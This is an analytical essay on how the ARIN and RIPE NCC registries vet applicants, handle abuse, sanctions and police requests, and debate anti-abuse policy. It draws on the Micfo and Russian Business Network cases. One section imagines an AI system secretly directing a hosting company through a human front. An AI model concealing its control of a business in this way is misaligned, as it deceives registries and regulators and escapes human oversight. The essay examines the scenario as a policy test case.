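The contract obliges the holder to keep its information current, answer ARIN's requests and obey the law when using ARIN's services. ARIN may suspend or end services if a government or court orders it to. The holder acknowledges that ARIN cannot control the content its customers make available. A complaint about a phishing page would therefore not by itself put the host in breach, though a court order could end its registration.

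If a holder materially breaches its duty to supply accurate information, ARIN may terminate the contract immediately by written notice. The holder has 60 days to fix most other breaches. If ARIN terminates the contract for either reason, it revokes the number and addresses at once.

A holder who disputes this must first try to negotiate. After 30 days, either side can send the dispute to a single arbitrator, whose decision is binding. Arbitration takes place in Washington for US holders, in Ottawa for Canadian holders and in Miami for the rest of the region. Either side can still ask certain courts for a temporary order that keeps things as they are.

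A draft of ARIN's *Registration Services Agreement* (2025), put to its board that January, would have replaced arbitration with mediation followed by the ordinary courts, but the version ARIN issued in August kept arbitration. ARIN's *Registration Services Agreement (RSA) FAQs* still lists binding arbitration as a standard term. Companies cannot negotiate their own terms, and ARIN changes the arbitration term only for government bodies whose own laws forbid it.

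The group behind the Micfo fraud was the first holder to invoke the clause, and it lost in 2019. ARIN (2019) reported that the award included revocation of the fraudulently obtained addresses and $350,000 for its legal fees. Notarised documents made fraud and intent easy to prove, according to ARIN's *Taking a Hard Line on Fraud* (2019).

The manual also lets ARIN review how a holder uses its resources. ARIN may do so when the holder asks for more, when ARIN suspects fraud or a breach of the rules on passing addresses to customers, or without giving a reason if it has not completed a full review in the past 24 months. Since 2025, a team of three has handled these reviews. The team first verifies the holder's representative by video and photo ID, then tells the holder what it must supply.

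An organisation that is materially out of compliance must return enough resources to comply, and ARIN may revoke them if it refuses. The organisation normally has at least six months to return them, but ARIN does not have to allow this time in cases of fraud or policy violation. The manual gives ARIN no additional authority to revoke legacy addresses, and the contract, which overrides the manual, forbids revocation just because a holder is not using its addresses.

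### The two registries compared

| | ARIN | RIPE NCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Businesses, non-profits and public bodies formed in the region, including individuals who trade lawfully there | Companies and private individuals with a need and an active part of their network in the region |
| Documents verified, and by whom | ARIN's staff confirm legal existence, and ask for photo ID on a video call if they flag the request | Staff check a trade-register extract with help from Dun & Bradstreet. iDenfy checks identity documents, always for individuals and on request for signers |
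| Intermediaries | None for an AS number. Providers and brokers may pass on addresses | A sponsoring LIR may apply for a non-member and is responsible for knowing its customer |
| Are owners identified? | No. A change of control needs permission | No. The RIPE NCC said in 2021 that it screened recorded shareholders, but its current rules do not require this |
| Sanctions law | US law. The manual and contract describe no screening procedure | Dutch and EU law, with names compared against a Dow Jones database |
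| Penalty for false data | Termination and revocation, and a report to the police if ARIN's lawyers suspect a crime. Neither the manual nor the contract sets a fixed ban | Termination, a report to the authorities and a five-year refusal that also covers the people involved |

Under an AFRINIC policy from 2005 and 2006, only a member in good standing can get an AS number (AFRINIC, 2005). If AFRINIC still applies that condition, an applicant in Africa must pay for membership, which ARIN does not require, and cannot have a sponsor deal with the registry, as an applicant in Europe can.

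## The view that a registry should only keep accurate records

The RIPE NCC closed no members in 2025 over abuse by their customers, and some engineers in RIPE's policy debates think this is right. They think a registry should keep an accurate record of who holds which number and leave what holders do to the courts and the police.

### Hilliard's six objections

The argument came up again in July 2026 on the mailing list of RIPE's security working group. It began when Max Grobecker (2026), in *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored and are being replaced*, complained that providers were swapping their abuse mailboxes for web forms, some with more than 20 fields. Another participant, Denis Walker, proposed a rule against systematically using addresses for certain kinds of abuse, with closure as the ultimate penalty. Nick Hilliard (2026), a veteran of these debates, led the opposition.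 He accepted that abuse was a serious problem, but thought that such proposals would turn the RIPE NCC into a "quasi-judicial and enforcement body". On 31 July he gave six objections:

1. **Competence.** The RIPE NCC registers numbers, and this gives it no standing to decide what is abusive or illegal.
2. **Jurisdiction.** It serves more than seventy countries and has no basis for acting as a court in any of them.
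3. **Authority.** No law gives it such powers.
4. **Liability.** It would have to rely on contract law, under which a judge can ask whether a penalty was proportionate and who should pay for the damage. Hilliard imagined a judge learning that the RIPE NCC had ruined a provider, and cut off all its customers, over "a single incompetent customer two contracts down the line".
5. **Speed.** For 25 years criminals have used fast flux, a technique that keeps changing the addresses behind a website's name. Withdrawing a registration is slow.
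6. **The proper remedy.** Withdrawal is the wrong response to abuse. Where the conduct is bad enough to justify it, criminal law would probably apply anyway.

When critics accused him of looking for reasons to do nothing, Hilliard raised further problems. Blasphemy carries the death penalty in several countries that the RIPE NCC serves and is lawful in many others, so somebody would have to choose which country's law to apply. Because the RIPE NCC is a monopoly provider, it might also have to convince a court that a withdrawal was not anti-competitive. Once this power existed, religious or political groups might try to widen the definition of abuse to cover things they disliked.

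Leo Vegoda (2026) asked, "Who would investigate claims? Who would judge?" He thought the RIPE NCC was well organised for handing out resources, but that taking them away was much harder and more expensive, so members would probably have to pay higher fees. Banks give some idea of the possible cost. Alex de Joode wrote on another RIPE list that about a quarter of Dutch bank employees work on meeting the banks' duty to keep criminals out. But he thought the RIPE NCC was likely to be given a similar duty unless its members made it easier to see who uses rented addresses and AS numbers, and he did not mean the figure as a defence of the present rules.

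One critic compared the RIPE NCC to a bank manager, who cannot claim to have no competence to judge whether a loan will fund a crime. Hilliard replied that the RIPE NCC's duty is to register addresses, and that how they are used is a matter for the courts and the law. He added that motorway operators knowingly let criminals use their roads, and that shops sell carving knives without checking the buyer. Serge Droz, a director of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, objected that a shop no longer controls a knife it has sold, whereas addresses are different. Hilliard conceded that the comparison was imperfect, but said Droz had identified the real disagreement, which is whether to use continued registration as leverage over the holder. That leverage is weaker than Droz implied, because the RIPE NCC controls the record but not the routing.

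### The RIPE NCC's own neutrality

The RIPE NCC sets out its neutrality principle in ripe-863. It believes that political disputes should not affect the means of communication, including correctly registered numbers. It takes no position on specific political disputes, commits to taking all lawful steps to keep its services running for members across the region, and names accurate registration as its main concern.

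This principle is narrower than Hilliard's view. It supports serving networks on both sides of a disputed border, but it would not prevent the RIPE NCC from acting against a host that shelters a phishing site, because phishing is not a political dispute. Anyone who wants the registry to stay out of such cases also needs Hilliard's arguments.

### Refusal, false data and customers' conduct

Hilliard argued against removing a holder because of what its customers do. Registries also refuse applicants and remove holders who have lied to them, and his objections are much weaker in those cases.

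| Objection | Refusing an applicant over its papers | Removing a holder for false data | Removing a holder for its customers' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Does not apply: the registry is judging its own application requirements | Does not apply: the question is whether the data are true | Applies, except in flagrant cases or after a court ruling |
| Jurisdiction | Hardly applies: the registry decides whom it contracts with | Hardly applies: the lie was told to the registry | Applies where national laws differ |
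| Authority | Does not apply: policy and procedure set the conditions | Does not apply: the contract allows it | Applies under the present rules |
| Liability | Hardly applies: a new host has no customers yet | Applies: customers may lose their addresses | Applies most strongly |
| Speed | Does not apply: the network has not started | Applies in part: discovery may take years | Applies |
| Proper remedy | Applies in part: forgery is a crime, but the registry need not wait for a trial | The same | Applies |

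The view that a registry should only keep accurate records supports removal for false data, because an entry based on forged papers is inaccurate. The RIPE NCC's five-year ban is harder to reconcile with this view, because the RIPE NCC would refuse a banned person who applied again with genuine papers, even though the resulting record would be accurate. The ban therefore punishes past behaviour, although the registry is well placed to judge how someone has behaved towards it.

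Refusal becomes contentious when it is based on what the applicant might do later. If the RIPE NCC rejected Example Hosting because its plans resembled those of a rogue host, it would be judging the company for abuse that had not happened, and the first objection would apply again.

Even for customers' conduct, the objections are not equally strong. The objection about authority rests on the current rules, which the community can change. The RIPE NCC can already end the contract of a member that repeatedly breaks RIPE policy, so if participants agreed on an abuse policy, the contract could be at least a starting point for enforcing it. Hilliard replies that contract law is a poor basis for such penalties, so the argument then depends on liability.

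The liability objection is strong, but innocent customers can already lose their addresses when the RIPE NCC closes a member for non-payment. However, an unpaid bill is easy to prove, and the member can avoid closure by paying it. It is much harder to prove that a host knew about its customers' crimes, and a court would probably want good evidence before it accepted the same harm to innocent customers.

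Gert Doering (2026), of the German provider SpaceNet, would expel members that are provably accomplices of abusers. He doubts that a workable threshold exists for negligent members, such as a network full of neglected websites that outsiders have taken over, and asks whether closing such a business would stand up in EU courts. His position seems to me the most defensible in the thread, because it keeps Hilliard's concern about innocent operators without protecting guilty ones. Somebody would still have to establish that a member is an accomplice. If that has to be a court, the RIPE NCC would act only after a ruling, and many rogue hosts would never face one. Jordi Palet (2026) would avoid the problem by having the registry check only whether holders deal with complaints.

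The objection that registries act too slowly is stronger for some kinds of abuse than others. Someone who rotates through other people's addresses every few minutes will have moved on long before a registry reaches a decision. A registry has more time to act against a rogue host that announces its own prefix for months.

### Sanctions as the accepted exception

The RIPE NCC does restrict some holders whose documents are in order, because sanctions law requires it to. According to ripe-864, the quarterly sanctions report that the RIPE NCC (2026) published in July, it freezes the registration of a sanctioned holder's resources but does not restrict their use, so the holder's network can still announce its prefixes. The holder keeps its resources but cannot transfer them or obtain more. A sanctioned member also keeps its contract.

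On 2 July 2026 the RIPE NCC's alerts stood as follows:

| Status | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or not applicable | 2,021 | A false match, an exemption, sanctions that do not affect the RIPE NCC's services, a US-only match or an ended contract |
| Under investigation | 110 | No new resources or transfers until staff clear the match |
| On hold | 16 | The holder does not cooperate or cannot supply the documents |
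| Frozen | 25 | EU sanctions apply to the RIPE NCC's services |
| Total | 2,172 | |

About 93% of the alerts have therefore led to no lasting restriction. The number of frozen holders has risen from four in April 2022 to 25, still a tiny share of the tens of thousands of holders in the region. Of the 41 holders that are frozen or on hold, 32 are registered in Iran, four in Russia, three in Belarus and two in Syria.

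These figures weaken the jurisdiction objection. The RIPE NCC applies EU law to an Iranian member regardless of Iranian law, because it is subject to EU law. Hilliard accepts that a registry must obey the laws of its home country. His objection therefore counts against asking a registry to judge conduct under seventy legal systems, but much less against a rule based on a single system.

The objection that a registry lacks the competence to judge hosts holds up better. EU governments decide whom to sanction, and the RIPE NCC only has to determine whether a holder is the listed party and whether the sanctions cover the registry's services. The EU can also sanction a hosting company, as it did with Stark Industries in 2025, and the registry then doesn't need to make its own judgment of the host.

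The holders on hold are a more awkward case for the record-keeping view. The RIPE NCC has not established that they are under sanctions, but restricts them because it cannot rule it out. They hold about 4.67 million of the 4.83 million IPv4 addresses that are frozen or on hold, and two Iranian members account for most of these. So the registry already imposes a reversible penalty on holders who do not answer its questions, without finding that they did anything wrong. A defender of the view can reply that sanctions law leaves the registry no choice, since it allows no grace period. Even so, the practice shows that a registry has options between doing nothing and closing a member's account. Walker regards such a freeze as nearly worthless against a rogue host, which can rent more addresses elsewhere and stop updating its records.

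The RIPE NCC also checks holders against the US sanctions list, although US law does not bind it. Dutch banks take that list into account, which affects whether the RIPE NCC can invoice a member and receive its payments.

### Police requests

If criminal law is the proper remedy, the police should be able to use it. Under the RIPE NCC's *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (ripe-865, 2026), police need a court order or another binding order under Dutch law to obtain confidential data from the registry or have it change a registration. Police outside the EU have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to act for it.

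Under the EU's eEvidence Regulation, EU authorities can now directly order the RIPE NCC to hand over or preserve electronic evidence in a criminal case. For anything else, presumably including an order to deregister a network, they too must use mutual legal assistance. The RIPE NCC examines every order and will challenge any that it considers unlawful. It normally informs the member concerned unless the law or the order forbids this, but it cannot do so for orders under the regulation.

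The RIPE NCC received 99 requests from law enforcement in 2025, down from a peak of 200 in 2023 (RIPE NCC, 2026). In 81 of them, law enforcement wanted to know who was using a particular IP address. The registry does not have that information, so it could only explain how to find the network responsible for the address. Dutch authorities sent eight binding requests for confidential data, the most in any year, and the RIPE NCC complied with all of them. It refused two foreign requests for such data because they were not binding.

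Only one request asked the RIPE NCC to change something. A foreign authority claimed that a member was based in a different country from the one in the public record, and asked for a correction. The RIPE NCC replied that it would need a binding order, and pointed to public information showing that it had no evidence for the claim. The request concerned the accuracy of the record, which is the registry's responsibility even on the narrowest view of its job. The RIPE NCC's caution is still understandable, because a registry that changed entries whenever a foreign police force asked would soon have an unreliable record.

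The RIPE NCC counted only two requests for a specific action from 2021 to 2025. Police may prefer to seize servers and arrest people, or they may have learned that they would need a Dutch order. Either way, those who say criminal law is the proper remedy are in practice relying on arrests, seizures and the cooperation of other suppliers, because it hardly ever operates through the registry.

### An AI-directed company with accurate papers

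Suppose an AI system replaces C as the secret controller of Example Hosting. Ms A knows whom she works for, the company's papers are all genuine, it pays its fees, and none of its customers breaks the law.

On the record-keeping view, the RIPE NCC should register this company and leave it alone. Every field in the record is correct, because none of them records who makes the decisions. The objections about competence and authority would both apply to a refusal. Staff would have to decide whether Ms A obeys the AI system or only takes its advice, and RIPE has no policy on what they should do in either case.

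People who hold this view could still accept intervention from outside the registry. A legislature could ban such companies, a court could order deregistration, or the state could strike the company off its register, so that it could no longer supply a valid extract. The EU could also sanction the company, but the freeze would leave the network running. In each case, some other body would first have to discover that an AI system was in charge.

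If an AI system applied under a stolen or invented identity, however, its record would be false, and even people who think a registry should only keep accurate records would want it removed once the RIPE NCC found out. Under this view, the treatment of an AI-directed company depends on whether its registration details are true, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is.

How much this view protects the company with honest papers depends on what an accurate record must contain. In the thread, Sergey Myasoedov claimed that the RIPE NCC had already begun enforcement when it started publishing company registration numbers. Doering answered that documenting unambiguously who holds a number resource is just what a registry does. The same reasoning could extend to beneficial owners. If RIPE's participants made the owner's name part of the record, Example Hosting, which has no human controller,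 would have to leave the field empty or enter a false name. The RIPE NCC could then refuse it to keep the record accurate, without judging its conduct.

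## The view that registries should refuse and remove abusive networks

Hilliard's opponents start by arguing that networks have little incentive to deal with abuse. In the discussion that Grobecker began, Denis Walker argued that LIRs leave complaints unanswered because RIPE policy lets them do so without consequences. Serge Droz argued that handling a complaint takes work but benefits strangers, such as the victims of a phishing page. A host that does nothing saves the wages and keeps the customer, so Droz expects hosts that ignore complaints now to start handling them only when ignoring them costs more.

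If he is right, the standard reporting system that Grobecker asked about would change little. Another participant, Michael Duffy, wrote that it would only give unwilling organisations another inbox to ignore. A penalty might work better, and the RIPE NCC could impose one through its contracts with every LIR. Hilliard thought this was overstated. He replied that organisations have plenty of reasons for not processing complaints and that a policy threatening closure is not the only possible remedy.

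Suresh Ramasubramanian (2026) compared the RIPE NCC to a bank manager. He thinks it has in effect a fiduciary duty to look after the address space on behalf of others, and should acquire any competence it lacks. He later added that even corner shops try to predict who will cheat them. Vegoda answered that the RIPE NCC is a natural monopoly, much like a utility, and cannot pretend to be the police or a court.

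Because the RIPE NCC is the only registry in its region, a network it refuses can only borrow or rent addresses, whereas a borrower refused by one bank can try another. The RIPE NCC therefore needs stronger evidence for a refusal than a bank does, and should offer an appeal, but its monopoly is no reason to ignore what it already knows about an applicant. Banks, though, make their checks because the law requires it, and no law gives the RIPE NCC a comparable duty.

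### The dispute over the Russian Business Network

In October 2009, Andy Auld, head of intelligence for the e-crime department of the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), discussed a rogue host called the Russian Business Network (RBN) at a security conference in London. According to Silicon UK's *Russian Police And Internet Registry Accused Of Aiding Cybercrime*, SOCA believed that RBN had hosted about a third of the world's pay-per-view child sexual abuse material at its peak. RBN was registered as a local Internet registry (LIR) and paid the RIPE NCC for its addresses. Auld said that, on a very harsh interpretation, the RIPE NCC had received criminal funds and was therefore involved in money laundering.

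Auld said that SOCA was not treating the RIPE NCC as a money launderer, although the headline made his interpretation sound like an accusation. He said the same interpretation would apply to ARIN, APNIC and AFRINIC. SOCA preferred to work with the registries. Money-laundering offences usually require knowledge or suspicion, and Auld is not reported to have claimed that the RIPE NCC had either when it took the fees.

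The RIPE NCC (2009) replied that in 2006 it had accepted a member with legitimate company papers, and that it could not have known when the company applied that it was a front for RBN. An audit then found that the member's use of its resources violated RIPE NCC policies, and the RIPE NCC closed its account and reclaimed all its resources in May 2008. The RIPE NCC added that it will work with any organisation unless the organisation fails to follow procedures or a Dutch court deems it criminal.

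Two days after that reply, MarcoH (2009) posted another statement to NANOG's mailing list, in which the RIPE NCC said that SOCA had apologised and that any connection between the RIPE NCC and RBN was "completely unfounded". The RIPE NCC is the only source for the apology, and its denial is hard to reconcile with its admission that it had registered a front for RBN.

Both sides can cite this case. A front company with genuine papers passed the checks, as Example Hosting would, and kept its resources for about two years, but the RIPE NCC eventually removed it without a court order by enforcing its existing rules. In 2012 Doering asked why an address range was different from a loaf of bread or a leased car. The leased car is the better comparison, because a leasing company has an ongoing contract with the driver and can end it if the driver breaks the terms.

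### Holders that nobody can identify

The broadcaster beIN made a different complaint in 2025, in a submission for the Notorious Markets list, in which the US government names businesses and places it associates with piracy. De Joode quoted from the submission on a RIPE mailing list. beIN said that rogue providers give the RIPE NCC false or incomplete details, such as unmonitored e-mail addresses, false business addresses and premises shared by many tenants. It said this prevents it from identifying the owners of offshore hosts or pursuing the piracy services that use them. It called the RIPE NCC's know-your-customer procedure "non-existent".

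This is an overstatement, since the RIPE NCC does verify that companies exist. The registration numbers it now publishes also help outsiders trace a company, but not whoever controls a shell company. De Joode believed that beIN mainly meant rented addresses, for which the record may not name the user. Stricter checks on the registered holder would not help in those cases.

In a reply to de Joode, Andrew (2025), a trustee of the Internet Watch Foundation, argued that know-your-customer checks across the industry would make life harder for malicious actors. A large share of the illegal child abuse images the foundation finds are on servers in Europe. Andrew, who is not a lawyer, also understood the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive to require such checks, but its specific duty to verify registration data concerns domain names, so it probably does not cover IP addresses.

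Sanctions provide another argument against neutrality. After the RIPE NCC freezes a sanctioned host's registration, the host is still listed as the legitimate holder of its prefix, and some operators check that listing before they accept an announcement. A critic can reasonably say that the RIPE NCC is still helping a company that governments have told others to stop helping. The RIPE NCC's defence is that it applies the sanctions as the law requires, and that the companies carrying the host's traffic have their own legal duties.

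### The hijacking proposal of 2019

A network hijacks a prefix by announcing it without the holder's consent. According to the RIPE NCC (2019) page on proposal 2019-03, hijackers do this to mislead the police about where traffic comes from, use addresses without paying for them, or impersonate, spy on or disrupt other networks. The proposal would have made intentional hijacking a violation of RIPE policy for anyone with a direct or indirect contract with the RIPE NCC.

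AFRINIC's *STAFF ASSESSMENT* (2019), on the equivalent proposal there, explains that only a pool of experts could confirm a hijack. Under the RIPE NCC text, the suspect could then object to the experts' report, and the experts would rule on the objections within two weeks. After they published the final report, the suspect would have two weeks to appeal. A different expert would then have up to four weeks to reach a final decision, and the RIPE NCC's Executive Board would ratify any finding of a violation.

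The proposers argued that hijacking defeats the purpose of a registry. This argument is strong even if a registry should only keep records, because a record of who holds a prefix is of little use if others can announce the prefix freely. However, registries may be unable to act against most hijackers. Owen (2019) objected on an AFRINIC mailing list that the vast majority are not registry members, though he allowed that the RIPE region might be an exception.

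The proposers withdrew the text in October 2019. The Executive Board and some participants had raised the concern that it would expose the RIPE NCC to unacceptable liability, and the proposers could not answer it (Schmidt, 2019, *2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn*). One supporter, Fi Shing, asked why tolerating crimes that cause millions of dollars of damage was not also an unacceptable liability. The likely legal answer is that a member who loses its addresses can sue the RIPE NCC under its contract, while most victims of abuse have no contract with it.

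Walker believed in 2026 that RIPE's participants have absolute authority over the rules. The 2019 proposal suggests that this authority has a limit. According to RIPE NCC's *Anti-Abuse Working Group Minutes RIPE 79*, the chair was surprised that the Board had said it would not do what the community might ask. He said that if the working group had approved the proposal, there might have been "a constitutional crisis of sorts".

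PTNOG's *The Anti Hijacking Policy Proposal* (2019) lists versions that the proposers had filed or planned with all five registries. A common rule would have kept hijackers from moving to a more lenient region.

### The mailbox proposal and its costs

A more modest proposal, 2019-04, would only have tested whether mailboxes for abuse complaints worked. RIPE NCC's *Validation of "abuse-mailbox"* (2019) includes a detailed estimate of the work involved.

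| | Existing check | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | Every six months, less often once accuracy improves |
| Method | Software tests each address without sending mail, and the RIPE NCC writes only to those that fail | The RIPE NCC e-mails a link to all of about 93,000 mailboxes, and each holder must respond |
| Tickets per year | About 6,000 | About 64,000 |
| Tickets that staff must handle | About 1,800 | About 19,200 |
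| Complaint forms | Allowed | Holders may not force people to use one |

The RIPE NCC said it would need about ten times as many staff for this work. In 2019 it had needed three temporary employees for the manual part of the first round of checks. Thirty people at an assumed €100,000 each would cost €3 million a year, or about €150 for each of the 20,056 members the RIPE NCC had in June 2026. The cost alone would probably not rule out the proposal, but members would also have to chase their customers about more than 70,000 mailboxes, and the benefit was uncertain.

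The check would have shown that a mailbox could receive messages, but not that anybody acted on them. A rogue host could click the link twice a year and delete every other message. Droz thought that an organisation that couldn't answer one e-mail every six months probably had other problems, so the check might at least have found neglected networks. Doering and Hilliard doubted that the check would reduce abuse.

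Nobody wrote in support during the final review period, and the working group's co-chairs withdrew the proposal in September 2020. Jordi Palet, its author, told co-chair Nisbet that earlier supporters had not restated their support. Nisbet answered that there would have been no clear consensus even if they had. Palet appealed, and the chairs of RIPE's working groups upheld the decision in October 2020.

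### What other registries have done

Palet's main argument in 2026 was that other registries had already adopted stricter rules. He said that APNIC and LACNIC had put them into effect, and that AFRINIC had accepted but not yet implemented them. In reply to Vegoda's question about who would judge complaints, Palet described a procedure that he thought required no investigation:

1. Every holder must accept complaints by a standard method, so far e-mail, and may not insist on a form.
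2. If the method does not work or the holder takes no action, the person complaining can escalate the case to the registry.
3. If the holder still doesn't comply, the registry can begin to reclaim its resources.

The registry would not need to decide whether spam is illegal, but it would need to judge whether a holder had ignored a complaint. That is easy if the mailbox rejects the message, but much harder if the holder says it investigated and found nothing. Palet's own RIPE proposal avoided this problem because it excluded how holders handle cases.

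Droz argued that APNIC and LACNIC also serve many jurisdictions, so the variety of laws in the RIPE region should not prevent similar rules there. Hilliard replied that those registries do something substantially different from what Droz was suggesting. Droz wanted the RIPE NCC to collect reports of holders that fail to act on abuse, starting with a few kinds such as spam. Hilliard asked how that would scale in a region of over a billion people, and who would pay for it.

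Evidence that the stricter rules reduce abuse is thin. Palet said that spam and other abuse had been falling constantly in the APNIC and LACNIC regions since the rules took effect, but he gave no figures. Even if he is right, better filters could have caused the decline, or spammers could have moved to other regions. Ipregistry, which sells data about IP addresses, reported in *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job* (2026) that 44% of the 260 APNIC addresses it sampled in August 2026 had an abuse contact that did not point to the network's operator. If the sample was random, the true share is probably between 38% and 50%. These contacts may still answer complaints, so the figure does not measure how many are ignored, but it suggests that years of mandatory, tested contacts have not given every complainant a direct route to the operator.

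### Walker's draft of August 2026

After Hilliard objected to closure as a penalty, Walker wrote a milder version of his rule, which appears in full in the correspondence with Nisbet (2026). It would ban the systematic use of RIPE addresses for denial-of-service attacks, malware, phishing, spam networks and password-guessing attacks. The procedure has four steps:

1. A prefix stays for 14 consecutive days on an approved blocklist, such as Spamhaus's DROP list, which covers networks and not infected home computers. Several prefixes of one LIR on the list at the same time would also count.
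2. A network operator or a national computer emergency team uploads the evidence to a RIPE NCC portal. The RIPE NCC sends the LIR a notice by registered letter, without assessing the evidence itself.
3. The LIR has 14 working days from delivery to remove the customer. If the prefix leaves the list, the case ends.
4. Otherwise, the RIPE NCC adds a public "NON-COMPLIANCE" tag to the LIR's records and freezes its ability to manage its routing certificates.

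The certificates belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). A registry certifies that a holder has certain addresses, and the holder signs a statement naming the AS number that may announce them. Many networks reject announcements that contradict these statements. Under a freeze, the LIR could not change its existing statements, but they would remain valid, so its innocent customers would stay online.

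Walker's claim that the LIR would then be unable to switch upstream providers to evade tracking goes too far, because the usual signed statement names only the network that originates the prefix. The freeze would be more useful against a rogue host that moves its addresses to a new AS number, a trick that CISA and its partners warn about. Networks that check the statements would reject the new announcement. But this works only for addresses that have a statement, which in June 2026 was 76% of the region's IPv4 space, according to the RIPE NCC.

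The draft deals usefully with rented addresses by sending the letter to the LIR responsible for them, so a broker that rents to a rogue host would face the tag and the freeze. Some brokers would probably drop the host to protect their reputation with honest customers.

In effect, Spamhaus would decide who is abusive. This spares RIPE NCC staff a judgment they aren't equipped to make, but it means that a private organisation's list would have consequences under a RIPE contract. A holder that disputes its listing would have to persuade Spamhaus. Walker's belief that the RIPE NCC would be completely insulated from liability is doubtful, because the RIPE NCC would impose the penalty and a court could ask it to justify that. Any damages would at least be smaller than for a closure. The draft is also inconsistent about the penalty, since one article threatens to suspend the LIR's "registry operation"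 while the procedure provides only for the tag and the freeze.

Droz liked the draft, but asked for a clearer definition of systematic abuse and a separate test of abuse mailboxes. He recalled a provider that fixed its missing abuse contact after he and others who block malicious .ch domains had blocked one of its domains. He expects a credible penalty to motivate negligent operators, but not criminal ones. In reply, Walker proposed the threshold for systematic abuse in step 1, and suggested that a dead mailbox also trigger the registered letter.

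On 6 August Walker said he was ready to submit the text formally, and Nisbet invited him to put it into RIPE's proposal template. It was still a mailing-list draft without a proposal number. But the working group had become more active since October 2025, when, according to RIPE NCC's *Security Working Group Minutes RIPE 91* (2025), it had no policies to discuss and no recent debate on its list.

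### Stricter checks on entry

Walker's draft would not affect applicants. The gaps in the present checks suggest four possible changes to the application process, each of which would also burden honest applicants.

The most direct change would be to identify beneficial owners. A company would name everyone who owns more than a set share, often 25% in other laws, or who controls it in some other way. The registry would check their identities, compare them with its sanctions data and ask for updates. Example Hosting can currently leave C out without lying. Under this rule it would have to name both Mr B and C, and lying about C would count as giving false data, which is grounds for termination and a five-year ban.

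One participant in the 2026 thread objected that know-your-customer checks cannot work because criminals can also commit identity fraud, but forging papers takes time and money and risks prosecution. Privacy is a more serious objection. In 2024 the RIPE NCC asked sponsoring LIRs to send some private individuals links to iDenfy for an identity check. Cavadore (2024), in *End user (natural person) ID check*, complained that LIRs had no information about how iDenfy processed the documents, and that an Amazon cloud service hosted the page. Lennart Seitz asked why individuals had to upload sensitive documents when companies needed only an extract that anyone can buy.

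James Kennedy, then the RIPE NCC's chief registry officer, answered that no public records exist for individuals, and that iDenfy is subject to EU data protection law and makes the checks faster and cheaper. Jochen Bern wondered why the RIPE NCC did not consider the EU's electronic identity scheme, which lets people prove who they are without sending a copy of a passport. That would intrude less on owners' privacy, but many applicants in the region live outside the EU and would still need another method.

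Binding checks by sponsors would fill the gap that de Wit described. A policy could list the questions a sponsor must ask, such as who owns the customer, who pays and what the network is for. Sponsors would keep the answers, the RIPE NCC would inspect a sample, and a sponsor without proper files would lose the right to sponsor. The cost would fall mainly on small operators. The RIPE NCC counted about 2,800 sponsoring LIRs in its assessment of the mailbox proposal, and there are now about 14,000 sponsored organisations, so the average sponsor could spread the cost over around five such customers. In the 2024 discussion, an LIR representative called Maxi suggested letting sponsors use the results of the iDenfy checks they already pay for through their fees, which would avoid checking people twice.

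Sponsors who risk a penalty might also refuse applicants from disputed territories, because those applicants' documents take longer to understand. The RIPE NCC could prevent this by deciding such cases itself and publishing which alternative documents it accepts.

A registry could also make new applicants wait for an AS number. This would hurt a host that changes its number often to escape a bad reputation. But a patient operator could form several companies in advance, while an honest new business would lose months of income. A delay could also push applicants towards rented addresses, as the IPv4 queue probably does already, and the registry sees less of that market. Probation would be better. The holder could start at once, but could not transfer its resources or get more until it passed a second check, perhaps after a year.

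Finally, the registries could share their bans. The RIPE NCC's five-year refusal covers only its own services, so a banned director could apply to ARIN the next day. Under a shared system, a registry that proved a forgery would tell the other four whom it had banned and why, and they would then refuse that person or check more closely. This would take little work, because the RIPE NCC, at least, finds very few such cases.

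A person banned by mistake could not register a network anywhere. Sharing bans would also send personal data from the EU to registries elsewhere. In a disputed territory, one government may call papers issued by the other false, so the system should cover only forged documents, not disagreements over which state may issue them. A safer version would treat another registry's ban as a reason for closer checks and let the person challenge it at the registry that imposed it.

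## Do the checks reveal who controls a company?

The proposals to identify owners, question sponsored customers and share bans all assume that companies deceive registries about who runs them. Courts and researchers have documented several such deceptions. Micfo, an American hosting company, invented the officers of its front companies. Impostors have registered networks in the name of genuine firms without their knowledge. The most common case is probably a real company whose documents are genuine but don't name whoever controls it.

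### How Micfo got its addresses

Amir Golestan ran Micfo from Charleston, South Carolina. At first the company asked ARIN for IPv4 addresses lawfully, according to the appeals court opinion in the Federal Public Defender's Office's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). ARIN had free IPv4 addresses until 2015, but applicants had to show that they needed them, and eventually Micfo no longer qualified for more. Golestan then applied through other companies, which he called Channel Partners. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Charleston Man and Business Indicted in Federal Court in Over $9M Fraud* (2019) dates the start of this fraud to February 2014.

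By ARIN's count, Golestan used 11 shelf companies, companies that somebody forms and leaves unused until a buyer wants one with some years on the register. He created websites for them and made up people to serve as their officers. ARIN received notarized affidavits in these people's names.

According to the indictment, ARIN granted the companies the rights to about 757,760 addresses, worth between $9.9 million and $14.4 million. Those values correspond to $13 and $19 per address, the prices in Golestan's deals. He sold 65,536 addresses at $13 each and another 65,536 for about $1 million, and had a contract to sell 327,680 more at $19, according to the indictment as quoted by the computer crime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019).

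Other counts differ. Prosecutors later referred to ten fictitious companies, and nine took part in the arbitration. The appeals court put the total at about 1.3 million addresses, including those Micfo obtained itself.

Golestan's main motive was probably money, but in a 2020 interview with KrebsOnSecurity he said he needed the front companies to stop organisations such as Spamhaus from interfering with his business. Spamhaus had begun blocking Micfo's addresses some years earlier, after some Micfo customers attracted attention. Using several company names let Golestan get around both ARIN's limits and Micfo's reputation.

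### How the fraud came out

ARIN's staff discovered the fraud in late 2018 while reviewing transfer requests from Micfo and one of the Channel Partners. In its account of the trial, ARIN calls these requests "likely a mistake" by Golestan. The review led staff to look more closely at the other companies, and ARIN blocked the $6.2 million sale.

ARIN then asked the Channel Partners for documents and an explanation. They sued, and just before Christmas 2018 they asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order against ARIN and demanded a hearing the next morning. The judge immediately ruled for ARIN. The companies had also begun an arbitration, but just before his deposition Golestan told the arbitrator that he would use his constitutional right not to testify.

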